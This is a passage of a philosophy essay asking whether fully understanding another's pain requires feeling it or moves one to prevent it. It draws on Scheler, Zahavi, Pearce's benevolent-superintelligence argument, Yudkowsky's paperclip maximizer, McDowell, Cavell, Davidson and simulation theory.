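Scheler's distinction would also fail if people could grasp a feeling only by having it. The psychologist Theodor Lipps believed something close to this. On his account, someone who sees an angry face tends to imitate it, which makes them angry, and they then project that anger onto the other person. Some current theories of how people understand other minds keep a version of this idea. Zahavi (2010), in *Empathy, Embodiment and Interpersonal Understanding*, describes the objections raised by the phenomenologists Scheler, Edith Stein and Edmund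 Husserl. They pointed out that people can see that a dog is happy from its wagging tail, which they cannot imitate. Lipps's process might explain why the observer becomes angry, but it does not explain how they learn that the other person is angry.

In the view that Zahavi takes from these writers, a person can experience another's emotion without having that emotion themselves. When a friend says that his mother has died, we see the distress in his face, but the distress is still his. A furious neighbour may make someone furious too, or frightened. Either feeling is a reaction to the neighbour's anger, so the person must already have grasped that anger. Zahavi calls this grasp "empathy", though it involves neither sharing the feeling, as affective empathy does, nor working out what the other person feels.

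This supports the middle position better for people than for machines. Zahavi adds that phenomenologists would generally accept that only someone with experiences of their own can experience another's. On that view, an observer may not need to feel a person's grief to perceive it, but a machine that had never felt anything could not perceive it. Perceiving a feeling is also different from being able to predict what someone will do. Alfred Schutz, whom Zahavi also discusses, noted that an onlooker may perceive a woodcutter's effort without knowing why he is cutting wood.

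Stephen Darwall, an American philosopher, explained why a person can understand someone's feelings without caring about them. In his 1998 account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy follows, sympathy is a distinct emotion felt from the standpoint of someone who cares about the other person's well-being, while empathy takes the other person's own standpoint. If a child is playing happily, unaware that she has a serious illness, someone who shares her feelings will be cheerful, but someone who cares about her will be sad. Taking up her standpoint more accurately would not produce that sadness, because she does not feel sad herself.

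People can also care about another mind without knowing what it is like to be that mind. In *First-Person vs. Third-Person Empathy* (2016), the essayist Brian Tomasik says that he cannot imagine being a beetle, because his own brain would influence the attempt too much. But he sees that beetles avoid some things and seek others, as he does, and concludes that a beetle's suffering matters. He finds this abstract reasoning less visceral than imagining himself in another's place, and thinks it can be weaker for that reason. Tomasik already cared about suffering before he considered beetles, so his case doesn't show that abstract knowledge would produce concern in a mind that had none.

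### Would a complete model of pain be in pain?

Kawoomba, a commenter in the 2013 thread, argued that a good enough predictor would feel the pain it models rather than only study it from the outside. If a paperclip maximizer can model a person with almost no error, Kawoomba reasoned, some part of its program must work in the same way as that person. Yudkowsky does not believe in philosophical zombies, which are physically just like people but feel nothing. Kawoomba inferred that if the person is in pain, the part of the program that models them must be in pain too. We say that a human being is in pain even though only part of the brain produces the pain, so Kawoomba concluded that we should say the same of the paperclip maximizer.

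Another commenter pointed out a gap in this argument. Zombies are supposed to be exact physical copies of people, and a program is not, so someone can reject the possibility of zombies and still doubt that programs feel anything. Kawoomba must also assume that anything organised like a person in pain is in pain, whatever it is made of.

Yudkowsky's reply disputed an earlier step in the argument, the inference that a model that predicts something accurately must work the same way as the thing it predicts. His example was the Goodstein sequence, a list of numbers that usually grows enormous before it falls. Mathematicians have proved that every such sequence ends at zero. One program could work through every step and report the last number, while another could skip the steps and print "0". Both would always be right, but the second would do almost none of the first's computation. A model of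 a person might take similar shortcuts, since predicting that a man will snatch his hand off a hot stove requires very little detail about him.

It is less clear that everything can be predicted by a short cut. The short program works because somebody proved a theorem, and there may be no comparable theorem about what a particular man will write about his burn ten years later. Yudkowsky did not claim that the paperclip maximizer would always find a short cut. He thought it quite likely that some of its models would be conscious, and said that it would have no reason to avoid this. Only people trying to build a machine that was good to humans would want it to check that its models were not persons. If he is right, prediction could itself cause suffering, since a machine that tested a threat on a thousand detailed models of a man might frighten a thousand minds.

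This would not necessarily make the machine kinder. A participant who agreed with Kawoomba that the models might suffer added that the machine would still act as though it did not care, unless the models had some special access to its planning or movements. The participant compared it to a rock with "suffering is wrong" painted on it, which will not swerve to miss someone's head. The machine might even understand that causing suffering is wrong without acting on it.

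This argument defeats the idea that a suffering part must change what the whole does, but it leaves doubt about whether the whole understands anything. Suppose the planning part of the machine queries a model about whether the man will pay a ransom, and receives only the answer "yes". There has been terror inside the machine, but the planner has learned no more about terror than it would from a table of statistics. The machine would be a predictor of Yudkowsky's kind with a part that suffers, and would lack the phenomenal understanding that the middle position describes.

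Rob saw this difficulty and asked whether a machine with conscious models inside it would have to become conscious in some more general way before it could use what they contained. He also suggested that one kind of experience might accurately represent another, so that a mind could know what someone's pain was like without being in pain. If that is possible, the machine would not need a part that suffers. If it isn't, the felt quality of the pain would have to reach the parts that make decisions, and the designer could no longer rely on separating those parts from the pain to keep the machine's goals unchanged.

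### Whether the knowledge can leave someone unmoved

Memory is a more ordinary test case than cruelty. A woman who broke her arm as a child may remember well how it hurt. Because the pain is over, she can know what it was like without the urge to stop it that she felt at the time. She would no doubt try hard not to break the arm again, but that is a fact about what she wants for herself, and we can't infer from it what she would do about a stranger's arm.

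Pearce's defenders can answer that memory and imagination supply only faint copies of pain. If pain itself includes an urge to make it stop, a copy good enough to convey how much the pain hurts might include some of that urge. On this view, Scheler's cruel person enjoys the victim's pain only because they feel a weak version of it, and would stop if they felt it at full strength.

Someone who felt a victim's pain at full strength would perhaps untie the victim. But they would be in agony themselves and would want their own agony to end. Untying the victim might end it, but so might shutting off whatever connected the two of them. Scheler made a similar point about suffering that spreads by contagion. The more someone else's suffering becomes *my* suffering, the less I can pity them for it. Zahavi reports a related point from Husserl, that if I had the same access to another's mind as I have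 to my own, the other would stop being another and become a part of me. Someone who insists that only full-strength pain counts as understanding has described a way of being in pain, but has not yet explained why it should lead to care for anyone else.

To refute the middle position, Pearce has to show that a mind that grasps the full strength of an agony, and knows the agony is someone else's, would not treat it as mattering less than its own for that reason.

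## The view that fully grasping suffering moves one to prevent it

Most people care more about their own toothache than about a stranger's broken leg. Pearce thinks this is a mistake about the world, though few of them would agree. In his view, people give their own pain extra weight because of an illusion, much as people once thought the sun went round the earth. He thinks a mind free of the illusion would care about anyone's agony as much as its own.

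### Pearce's argument

Pearce (2012), in *The Biointelligence Explosion*, argued that a mind that understood everyone's experience would be benevolent, and he added further steps in the thread the following year. Put together, the argument is:

1. A mind is intelligent to the extent that it represents the world adequately.
2. First-person experience is part of the world, so a mind that represents everything about pain except what it feels like has left something out.
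3. To represent someone's agony adequately, a mind must have that agony as if it were its own.
4. Agony that a mind has as its own disturbs it and makes it want the agony to stop.
5. The special weight that each of us gives our own viewpoint rests on an illusion, which a mind with an adequate picture of the world would not share.
6. A full-spectrum superintelligence, which represents everyone's experience adequately, would therefore not wantonly hurt anyone.

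Pearce admits that benevolence and intelligence seem unrelated, since some sociopaths do well on IQ tests. But he holds that a mind can represent a thing more or less faithfully. Someone who has only read that a song is sad has a very thin idea of the song, and on Pearce's view a sociopath's idea of a victim's suffering is similarly thin.

His model of a faithful representation is mirror-touch synaesthesia, a condition in which people who see a needle go into someone else's hand feel something in their own. He imagines a superintelligence with a far more powerful version that covers everyone's thoughts and moods as well as their injuries. He wrote in the comments on HedWeb that nobody with such a capacity could run a slaughterhouse, because harming another creature would be like harming oneself.

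He thought the step from being in agony to being disturbed by it hardly needed an argument. He wrote that extreme distress is disturbing by its nature, and that panic is bad for whoever feels it, whether fish, cow or human.

Pearce argued that self-centredness is an illusion. He held that each person experiences the world as centred on their own body, and that natural selection favoured animals that behaved as though it were. In one of his examples, two slaveholders, Jane and Jill, both want a comfortable life and know that their slaves want freedom even more. Jill frees her slaves, but Jane keeps hers because she can feel her own wish for comfort and cannot feel their wish for freedom. Pearce thinks that Jane has mistaken a limit on what she can feel for a fact about what matters. He adds that Jill already overcomes the same limit when she leaves her savings alone, since she cannot now feel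 how much she will mind being poor in old age.

The word "wantonly" narrows the conclusion. Pearce does not promise that a full-spectrum superintelligence would be friendly to humans in particular, any more than to Aryans in particular. He doubts that it would want people to go on as they are, given what they do to other animals, and suggests that it might rebuild them to be happier and cleverer. He cannot rule out that it would turn them into matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. If his argument works, it excludes cruelty and neglect, but it doesn't guarantee that human beings would still exist.

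### Sadists

Pearce argues that a torturer who enjoys a victim's panic is not a counterexample, because the victim doesn't find the panic at all enjoyable and a mind that represents it that way has misrepresented it. He suggests that watching the victim squirm releases opioids, the brain's own painkillers, in the parts of the torturer's brain that produce pleasure, and that this pleasure distorts the torturer's idea of the victim's experience. Similarly, he says, an electrode in the right part of the brain can make everything seem funny, even one's own child drowning, though nothing about the drowning is funny.

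This may well explain some cruelty. A crowd that laughs at a frightened man may have stopped noticing how frightened he is. But taking pleasure in someone's panic is different from thinking that the panic is pleasant. A surgeon who pricks a patient's foot after spinal surgery is delighted when the patient yelps, because the yelp shows that the nerves work, but she doesn't think the needle felt nice. A sadist may likewise take pleasure in a victim's pain without thinking that it feels good. If that pleasure grows with the victim's pain, as Scheler held, the sadist must have some idea of how bad the pain is.

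Pearce can answer that the surgeon and the sadist both have only a limited idea of the pain, and that neither would enjoy feeling it. But the argument then depends entirely on the premise that one must feel agony to represent it adequately, and the sadist's enjoyment is no longer the evidence that something is missing. Representations do not usually need to share the properties of what they represent. A map of a desert, for example, need not be hot. Pain may be an exception if nobody can learn what it is like from a description. But the woman who remembers breaking her arm knows what it was like without being in agony again.

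Pearce points out that a person in blind panic loses the capacity for reflection, which raises another difficulty for his view. A superintelligence that felt a victim's panic exactly as the victim does would be unable to plan a rescue. If it stayed composed enough to plan, it would be feeling the panic differently from the victim, and by Pearce's standard it would not have represented it completely. He might put the panic in one part of the mind and the planning in another, but the designer of a paperclip maximizer would use the same separation to stop its model of a frightened person from affecting its goals.

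### What the insentient optimizer leaves in dispute

Pearce's concession that a narrow superintelligence might turn everyone into paperclips fits his other views. He thinks digital computers have no experiences, and he expects full-spectrum superintelligence to come from people who edit their own genes. He had already allowed that someone might program an insentient machine to turn the world into "dolorium", matter arranged to suffer as much as possible, "without the slightest insight" into the significance of what it was doing. Such a machine would have to know a great deal about what makes creatures suffer, so he seems to concede that a machine without experiences could have predictive understanding as well as power.

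In 2019 G Gordon Worley III commented on Pearce's *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?*, a reprint of the argument on the website Qualia Computing. Worley objected that people model others with the same machinery they use to model themselves, and that a superintelligence that worked differently would have no reason to develop empathy. Someone writing as algekalipso replied that a machine without experience could take over the world, and that Pearce's argument was no reason to stop worrying about such machines. But such a machine would not be full-spectrum, algekalipso added, because it could not investigate the many kinds of experience that evolution has never used.

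Therefore, nobody can use Pearce's argument to predict that a machine will be safe because it is clever. They would first have to know that the machine was full-spectrum, and its good behaviour would not prove that. The remaining practical disagreement is about what would happen to an optimizer that came to know agony first-hand.

Pearce compared a paperclip maximizer to someone building a perpetual motion machine, who would stop on grasping the second law of thermodynamics. He thought the maximizer would also stop if it were consumed by unbearable agony, and that until then it did not understand what it was doing. But the inventor wants a working machine, and stops on learning from the law that this one cannot work. Learning what agony is like does not show a paperclip maximizer that its factories will not work. The comparison holds only if knowledge of agony can give an agent a new aim,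 as well as better information about how to achieve its existing aims.

### Seeing suffering as a reason

The philosopher John McDowell argued in *Are Moral Requirements Hypothetical Imperatives?* (1978) that the way a kind person sees a situation can be enough to explain why they help. This contradicts the common view that two people can see a situation in exactly the same way and yet only one helps, because only one wants to. Suppose a host keeps teasing a shy guest. A friend might take the host aside and say that he doesn't know what it means for someone to be shy and sensitive. The host may already know that the guest blushes easily and will probably leave early. According to McDowell, he doesn't see the guest's shyness in a way that makes it a clear reason to stop. A kind person does, and so changes the subject. We can add that they wanted to spare the guest, but anyone who saw everything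 the kind person sees would want this too.

McDowell's account fits the way people often learn to be considerate, by having things pointed out to them, and it does not require the kind person to feel the guest's embarrassment. The obvious difficulty is a host who sees that he should stop but carries on anyway. In *Virtue and Reason* (1979), McDowell answered that a competing desire clouds such a person's appreciation of what he notices. But without evidence of clouding beyond the failure to act, this answer assumes what it is supposed to show. A con artist may also see the guest's shyness as a reason to do something, so McDowell needs the kind person to see the guest more fully than the con artist does, not just differently.

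Even if McDowell is right, his view doesn't fully support Pearce's. McDowell thinks people acquire a kind person's way of seeing situations through their upbringing. In replying to Philippa Foot, he agreed with her that someone who lacks it need not be irrational. So a paperclip maximizer could lack it without having made any mistake in its reasoning.

In *Knowing and Acknowledging* (1969), Stanley Cavell wrote that another person's suffering makes a claim on whoever knows about it, and that knowing about it properly involves responding, which he called acknowledging the suffering. A man who says "I know she's in pain" indifferently seems not to have taken in what pain is. Yet Cavell did not think that everyone who knows of another's suffering feels sympathy, since they may feel glee, or nothing. He described ignorance as an absence of knowledge, and a failure to acknowledge as the presence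 of something, such as callousness, exhaustion or coldness.

Cavell's distinction helps explain why indifference can look like a failure to understand. But it counts against Pearce's view that the indifferent person has an inaccurate picture of the world. A man who steps over an injured stranger may not be missing any fact, and teaching him more about the stranger's pain might not make him stop.

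Backström (2019), in *Philosophy of mind and/as the repression of interpersonal understanding*, goes further than Cavell and argues that perceiving pain as pain is inseparable from compassion. He imagines someone who knows that a pill calms a patient and that a pinprick makes her scream, and who uses either with complete indifference, as if learning how a machine works. Nothing would show that this person perceived how painful the pain was. They might cause great suffering, but Backström thinks they would be incapable of cruelty. A cruel person does perceive the pain, and in his view cruelty is repressed and perverted compassion, because nobody would care to hurt someone whose suffering did not affect them.

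Backström and Pearce both deny that anyone can perceive agony fully and be simply indifferent to it, but they disagree about the sadist. Pearce thinks the sadist fails to represent the victim's panic. Backström thinks the sadist is moved by it and turns against that feeling, which better explains a torturer who knows exactly what hurts. But Backström's view is hard to test because it counts any indifference as either blindness to the pain or hidden compassion. He treats even personal distress as compassion gone wrong, but when that distress drives people away, the sufferer still gets no help.

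### What a first pain teaches

Other philosophers have looked for the motive in pain itself. Guy Kahane adapts Jackson's story about Mary, replacing her first sight of colour with a first pain, such as a burned hand. According to Mørch's *Phenomenal Knowledge Why*, Kahane holds that Mary would learn what pain is like, why it is bad, and why we should not inflict it on others.

Kahane's *Feeling pain for the very first time* (2009) uses this "normative knowledge" (knowledge of what is good or bad, or of what there is reason to do) to argue against theories on which all of a person's reasons depend on what they want, or would want after thinking it over. Kahane argues that such theories cannot explain what Mary knows after the burn. She might have had no wishes about pain before it, so on these theories the burn could give her a new desire and therefore a new reason. But it seems to her that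 she has found something out.

If Kahane is right, an agent with any goals might learn from a single burn that there is a reason to prevent pain. Pearce's view requires something like this, but it also requires the agent to act on that reason. People often recognise a good reason and ignore it. For example, a smoker may know why she should stop and still light another cigarette. Kahane's argument is about what there is reason to do, so it could succeed even if some agents never cared.

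Mørch makes a claim about what people actually do. She imagines a woman called Maya who has never felt pain and doesn't know that people avoid it. Maya steps on a nail. Mørch thinks Maya could predict at once that she, and anyone else who felt this, would try to avoid feeling it again unless they had some other reason not to. Maya could predict this from the feeling alone, without first watching how people behave. But her prediction is about whoever has the pain, and she can't predict from the feeling in her own foot what she will do when someone else steps on the nail.

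Sharon Hewitt, who later published as Sharon Hewitt Rawlette, tried to show why other people's pain matters as well as one's own. In *Normative Qualia and a Robust Moral Realism* (2008), she argued that all unpleasant experiences share a felt quality that only the word "badness" describes accurately, and that all pleasant ones share a felt goodness. She held that people get their ideas of good and bad from these qualities, so agony is bad in itself by the meaning of "bad".

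The philosopher G. E. Moore objected to definitions of this kind because one can always sensibly ask whether pleasure is good. Hewitt gives two reasons why the question seems open. One is that people may be asking whether a pleasure is good all things considered, which depends partly on what it leads to, as with the pleasure of a fifth drink. The other is that they mistake the goodness or badness of things they associate with pleasure for the goodness or badness of the pleasure itself.

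Hewitt holds that the badness of an experience does not depend on anyone's judgement about it, and that it gives other people reasons too. On this view, anyone who pursues something other than the greatest balance of good over bad experience for everyone is arbitrarily ignoring some of the good and bad. This supports Pearce's complaint about Jane better than the comparison with astronomy does. Her mistake would be to treat bad experiences as if they counted only when they were hers.

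But Hewitt claims less than Pearce about motivation. She argues that believing in objective value puts pressure on a person's self-interested bias. A person can resist that pressure, and some agents might not feel it at all. Yudkowsky said in the thread that a paperclip maximizer has no interest in avoiding arbitrariness, so it could agree that it was being arbitrary and carry on.

### Why pain and not paperclips

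Yudkowsky once held a view like Pearce's. He read some of Pearce's work at sixteen, and he dates his definite rejection of the idea to 2003. By the time of the thread, he thought Pearce's standard of understanding would work equally well for any goal. Suppose a sentient paperclip maximizer has a feeling that amounts to an instruction to make paperclips. If knowing what a feeling is like requires being moved by it as the creature that has it is moved, then knowing what it is like to be this creature requires wanting paperclips above all else. Humans would then understand the maximizer as poorly as it understands them.

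Pearce answered that he had seen no convincing evidence that value could exist apart from pleasure and pain. He returned to his example of a human fanatic conditioned to adore paperclips. If surgery cut or a drug blocked the connections between the fanatic's pleasure centres and his idea of a paperclip, paperclips would stop seeming valuable to him. An intelligent fanatic would learn enough neuroscience to realise this, and would see that the value of paperclips had come from pleasure. Agony, in Pearce's view, is instead bad in itself for the person feeling it, even if it is not about anything.

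If he is right, pain and paperclips really do differ for creatures whose goals depend on pleasure. But learning where a value comes from does not always destroy it. Many parents know that hormones contribute to their love for their children, and they still love them. The reply also does not apply to the paperclip maximizer that Yudkowsky described, which never enjoyed paperclips. Pearce asked how anything could matter without pleasure or pain. Such a machine would still make paperclips even if nothing mattered to it in the sense he meant.

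Pearce tried to imagine a mind that felt pleasure and pain and also directly felt the value of paperclips. He could not say on what basis it would choose between them, and wrote that he was "floundering". He also made a concession that goes further than his earlier one about insentient machines. If a shortage of paperclips caused a superintelligence anguish beyond anything humans feel, he said, it would be entitled to put its own anguish ahead of human despair.

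On this view, a mind could represent human suffering perfectly, weigh it impartially and still make the paperclips. Suppose its anguish were ten times as bad as the despair of everyone standing in its way. Pearce could say that it ought to cure its anguish, as his fanatic might, and leave the people alone. But whether it did so would depend on what else it felt and wanted, and it would understand the people equally well either way.

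### Ending their pain or one's own share of it

Pearce still has to explain why a mind that shares a victim's agony wouldn't relieve its own pain by cutting itself off from the victim. He can reply that a full-spectrum mind would know the victim was still in agony and would not count its own relief as enough. This answer is reasonable, but shared pain explains only why the mind wants to stop hurting. Its concern for a victim whose pain it no longer feels has to come from impartiality.

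The argument therefore depends heavily on whether partiality is a mistake. Jane the slaveholder can care more about her own comfort without believing anything false. She can accept that her slaves' wish for freedom is stronger than her wish for comfort, and that the universe has no centre. When Pearce raised the illusion of being at the centre in the thread, shminux replied, "I am the center of my personal universe", and denied being a psychopath. Similarly, parents who would rescue their own child before two children they don't know understand that rescuing the other two would save more children.

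Jill's pension is harder to dismiss. She cannot feel her future poverty any more than she can feel a slave's longing, yet she would be foolish to ignore it. If being unable to feel her future poverty does not justify discounting it, she needs some other reason to discount the slave's longing. The usual reason is that the slave is a different person, while the pensioner will still be Jill.

Pearce expects a superintelligence to give up what he regards as false notions of personal identity. In the comments on Pearce's reprinted argument, algekalipso likewise held that a full-spectrum mind would reject the view that each person is a separate subject and, if rational, would therefore aim at the well-being of sentient creatures in general. Many philosophers would dispute this account of identity. A mind that rejected this account could know exactly how much the slave suffers and still put itself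 first without contradicting itself.

Pearce doubts that closer access to other minds would be enough to make people kinder as they are now. He thinks brain scanning should soon make a kind of telepathy possible, which might prevent wars that arise from misunderstanding. But many human thoughts are ill-natured, so he predicts that most people would find sharing them traumatic and that most personal relationships would end bitterly. He blames this on limitations that a superintelligence would not have. If he is right, the effect of knowing other minds depends heavily on what the knower is already like.

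### What "fully" adds

Pearce could protect his thesis from every counterexample by saying that anyone who remains unmoved has not *fully* understood. The thesis would then be true by definition, and it would give us no reason to expect any particular mind to be kind. His description of full-spectrum superintelligence comes close to this. One of the six requirements he lists is a way of telling the important from the trivial, because intelligence involves understanding what matters. He admits that what matters is "hugely contentious". If a mind must give suffering its proper importance to count as full-spectrum, then every full-spectrum mind will care about suffering by definition.

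The thesis is more informative if we can check how well a person understands a pain without asking whether it moves them. An experimenter could test whether the person can judge how bad the pain is, distinguish it from other pains and imagine it vividly, and then separately check whether they help. Pearce sometimes writes as if he would accept such a test. He says that representations can be more or less faithful, which suggests that people should become more concerned as their grasp of a pain improves.

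Pearce's explanation of sadism also suggests an experiment. He says that masochists would stop enjoying pain if they took a drug that blocks opioids. If he is right about sadists, the same drug should stop them from enjoying a victim's panic. If a sadist who took it was horrified and untied the victim, that would be good evidence for Pearce. If the sadist lost interest and left, Pearce would have to say either that the sadist still had not understood the panic, or that understanding it was not enough to make the sadist help.

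## The view that making sense of people requires sharing much of their outlook

The American philosopher Donald Davidson thought that people can understand one another only because they agree about a great many things. A sadist and a victim, for example, disagree about whether the pain should go on, but both believe that knives cut and that neighbours might hear a scream, and both would rather be warm than cold. Davidson's view concerns shared beliefs, values and standards of reasoning, so it doesn't require anyone to feel what another person feels.

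### Interpreting a stranger

Davidson asked how someone could come to understand a speaker of a completely unknown language without a dictionary or translator, a task he called radical interpretation. Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas, in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, describe the circle that the interpreter seems to face. Working out what a sentence means requires knowing what the speaker believes, but finding out what the speaker believes requires knowing what the sentences mean. Davidson proposed that the interpreter assume the speaker's beliefs are mostly true and work out the meanings from there.

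Siantonas (2023), in a doctoral thesis on interpretation, discusses Davidson's example of a German speaker, Kurt, who says "Es regnet" when it is raining and not otherwise. This suggests the sentence means that it is raining, but only if Kurt is usually right about the weather. If he were usually wrong, the same observations would suggest that it means the weather is dry. The interpreter therefore has to assume that Kurt gets most things right and reasons fairly well. Davidson called this assumption the principle of charity.

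Davidson thought interpreters had no choice but to follow the principle of charity, which means assuming that other people's beliefs are mostly true. Siantonas finds two reasons for this in Davidson's work. First, if something were wrong about nearly everything, we would have no grounds for thinking that it had beliefs at all. Second, people can be mistaken about a thing only if they also have true beliefs about it. A woman who wrongly says that there is milk in the fridge must know a fair amount about fridges, or we could not tell that she was talking about one.

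Davidson took this view so far that he doubted anyone had ever really believed the earth was flat. Siantonas objects that Aristotle argued against several philosophers who did believe it, and that taking him at his word would be more charitable to Aristotle. People can be badly wrong about the shape of the earth and still know that it is the thing under their feet. Charity therefore requires agreement about everyday matters, such as rain and milk, more than about large theories.

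### From beliefs to values

Davidson, in *Expressing Evaluations*, extended the argument to what people want. He pointed out that choices reveal beliefs as well as desires. Suppose a climber wants to see into the next valley. An easy mountain may have the view, and a harder one certainly does. The climber values climbing the hard mountain exactly midway between an easy climb with the view and an easy climb without it. If they choose the easy mountain, this shows that they think it more likely than not to have the view.

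Anyone who reasons in this way must already know what the options are. A radical interpreter may know only that a speaker would rather have one sentence true than another, without knowing what either means. Davidson's solution was again to assume agreement. The interpreter must match the speaker's values with their own, not in all matters but "in enough to give point to our differences".

He argued that we identify what people want partly by what causes them to want it, and that we have to presume that similar causes produce similar wants. If a stranger comes in from the snow, holds his hands to the stove and says the same few words whenever someone opens the door, we guess that he wants it shut. If we didn't presume that he dislikes the cold as we do, we would have no more reason to guess this than to guess that he wants it left open.

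In *The Interpersonal Comparison of Values*, Davidson allowed for a good deal of disagreement. He thought differences about particular acts are usually easier to understand than differences about general principles. Sometimes the best interpretation attributes to a person a wish that the interpreter hates, because any other interpretation would make nonsense of the rest of what the person says. He also warned against confusing his view with the advice to treat other people's attitudes with "imaginative sympathy". Whether or not we follow that advice, we must already have made sense of most of what the other person believes and wants. Shared values can also cause conflict, as when two buyers who understand each other very well are rivals because they love the same house.

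Davidson's argument is convincing about where interpretation has to start, but less so about how much agreement must remain at the end. Someone who has never liked sweet things can learn that most children do, and can then understand why a child is begging for ice cream. Davidson could reply that this person still enjoys some foods. It is less clear what he should say about an agent whose only final goal is making paperclips. It would have many ordinary preferences, such as wanting its factories to work and its clocks to be accurate, but only as means to that goal. Davidson held that a creature we could not even in principle understand in terms of our own beliefs and values would not have what we mean by "thoughts". If the paperclip maximizer were such a creature, we would have to describe it as something other than a thinker with a strange goal, but it would be just as dangerous.

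Davidson's argument also gives no reason to expect the maximizer to change. He treated common ground as a condition of understanding, so it must be there from the start. A machine without it would fail to interpret people, but it might still predict their movements, as an astronomer predicts a comet's.

### Grandy's principle of humanity

Richard Grandy, another American philosopher, proposed a less demanding "principle of humanity" in 1973. As Siantonas explains, it says we should interpret others by analogy with ourselves, asking what we would believe and do in their position, including what mistakes we would make.

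In Grandy's example, a party guest called Paul says that the man with a martini is a philosopher. The man in front of him is drinking a martini but is not a philosopher. A philosopher is also drinking one in the garden, where Paul cannot see him. Paul is obviously talking about the man in front of him, and has made a mistake that any of us might have made. If we aimed to make him right as often as possible, we would have to say that he was talking about the man in the garden. Davidson came to allow for such mistakes, writing that the easiest errors to accept in others are those we might have made in their position, so he and Grandy disagreed less than the example suggests.

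The important part of Grandy's principle for values is that a person's beliefs and desires should connect in a way we can follow. Siantonas imagines a man who wants to dance with an abacus and believes that doing so will halve the number of shots on goal by Leeds United, a football club. We would have no idea what he might do next, whereas we would have some idea what to expect from a bridegroom who wants to dance with his bride but is afraid of looking clumsy.

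By Grandy's principle, a paperclip maximizer is easy to understand. It wants paperclips, believes that wire can be bent into them, and buys wire, as we would if we wanted paperclips. It could likewise understand why a father saves for his daughter's schooling, by working out what it would do if it wanted her to go to school. The principle thus requires both sides to get from wants to actions in the same way, but not to have the same wants.

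### Theory and simulation

Davidson and Grandy asked what could justify an interpretation. Psychologists and philosophers have also tried to explain how people interpret one another in everyday life. Godfrey-Smith's *Folk Psychology as a Model* describes the two main accounts. According to the theory-theory, people use a theory of how minds work. According to simulationism, they reproduce another person's thinking in their own reasoning mechanisms. This is roughly what Yudkowsky had in mind when he wrote that people predict one another by imitation.

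In *Mindreading*, Otterski illustrates the theory-theory with a well-known test for children. A doll called Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and another doll moves it to a box. The child has to say where Sally will look when she comes back. A child with a theory can reason that people look for things where they believe them to be, and that Sally believes the marble is in the basket. A child who simulates would imagine having put the marble in the basket and wanting it back, and would feel inclined to look in the basket.

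In *Simulation and Understanding Other Minds*, Roush (2016) sets out the steps of a simulation, following the philosopher Alvin Goldman. Suppose a woman is going on holiday and wants to hide her rings from burglars.

1. She takes on pretend beliefs and desires as inputs. She imagines that she is in a stranger's house, has ten minutes and wants jewellery.
2. She runs her own decision-making process on these inputs. It runs "offline", meaning that the result does not control what she does. The result is a decision to start with the bedroom drawers.
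3. She attributes this decision to the burglar.

She then puts the rings in a bag of frozen peas. She uses the burglar's decision as information and acts on her own desire, which is to thwart the burglar. If running the process had committed her to its result, she would have searched her own drawers. The method works if she and the burglar make decisions in similar ways, and Roush notes that their beliefs and desires can differ widely.

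Simulationists disagree about how simulation works. Goldman thought people recognise the resulting state in themselves before attributing it to someone else. Robert Gordon thought people can simulate others without using concepts such as belief. Jane Heal emphasised thinking about the same subject as the other person. One can predict what a colleague will conclude from a set of accounts, for example, by going through them oneself. Many people now combine simulation with some theory because, as Otterski points out, a simulator usually needs to know how beliefs and desires are related.

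Simulating someone carries some risk to one's own outlook. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the need to "quarantine" attitudes that the other person doesn't share, and simulators must also keep the other person's attitudes from becoming their own. Roush warns that simulating can wear on the simulator and lead to unintended mimicry. A journalist who spends months rehearsing a swindler's excuses might start to use them. But picking up attitudes this way would be a failure of the method, and it would be as likely to make someone crueller as kinder, depending on whom they simulated.

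Roush also argues that theory and simulation provide understanding for the same reason. A thermometer can tell someone that it is cold without giving them any idea why. To understand why something is so, a person's belief must respond to the facts that make a difference to it, by about as much as those facts do. If *p* is the claim to be understood and *q* is a relevant fact, the condition is roughly:

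P(person believes *p* | *q*) / P(person believes *p* | not *q*) ≈ P(*p* | *q*) / P(*p* | not *q*)

Suppose a colleague is three times as likely to leave work early when she has a train to catch. On Roush's account, someone who understands why she leaves early should be about three times as likely to expect it on those days. A person could meet this condition without understanding her, by copying the predictions of a well-informed friend, so Roush also requires the person to go through a process with the same structure as the colleague's own. Either a good theory or a good simulation can provide such a process. Neither condition requires the person to want what the colleague wants.

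### Re-enacting someone's reasons

Simulation resembles an older idea in the philosophy of history. *The Mental Simulation Debate* (1994) recounts how mid-twentieth-century philosophers argued about whether methods that explain the physical world would also explain what people do. The British philosopher R. G. Collingwood thought that historians need a different method. To understand why Caesar crossed the Rubicon, he held, a historian has to think through Caesar's situation and re-enact the thoughts that led him to cross.

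The philosopher Carl Hempel objected that re-enacting Caesar's reasoning could only suggest explanations for why he crossed the Rubicon. Historians might feel that they would have crossed too, but to explain the event they need evidence that people like Caesar generally act that way in such situations. William Dray, defending Collingwood, replied that we explain actions by showing that they were the appropriate thing to do. Hempel answered that this shows at most why Caesar *should* have crossed, and doesn't explain why he did.

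According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Karsten Stueber accepts much of Hempel's criticism but still thinks re-enactment is necessary. A belief is a reason for an action only in combination with other thoughts, and nobody has managed to write down rules for picking out the relevant ones. Suppose a woman turns down a promotion although she wants more money. The relevant beliefs are that her father is ill and that the new job is in another city. Stueber thinks we identify these beliefs by thinking the matter through as she would.

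This account describes well how people understand each other, but it doesn't show that there is no other way. A machine might learn from many examples which facts tend to matter to people, without anyone writing down the rules. Re-enactment also doesn't require agreement. A historian can follow a knight's reasons for refusing to retreat by giving honour the weight that the knight gave it, and afterwards think the decision was foolish.

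### Seeing the point of an aim

The American philosopher Stephen Grimm thinks that to understand people, we must not only follow their reasoning but also see what they aim at as in some way good. Morales examines this view critically in *On understanding people, structure, desires, and ourselves*, and describes it as adding a second kind of understanding to the grasp of structure, such as what causes what.

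A neighbour might spend every weekend photographing manhole covers. We could know exactly how he plans his trips and which town he will visit next, and still be baffled. Then he shows us that each foundry had its own patterns, most of which are disappearing. We now see some value in his hobby, though we have no wish to join him. Grimm's condition is therefore easier to meet than it sounds, because an aim can be worth something without being worth pursuing, let alone worth what the other person gives up for it.

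Grimm's view may not help Pearce when applied to pain. If understanding a man with a burn means seeing that relief would be good, an agent that understood him would apparently have to see some good in relieving him. But it might see this only within a simulation, as the woman with the rings saw the appeal of the bedroom drawers. Grimm's defenders could say that she understands the burglar because she really thinks jewellery is worth having. In that case, an agent that found no human aim attractive would lack Grimm's kind of understanding, though it would still know what people were going to do.

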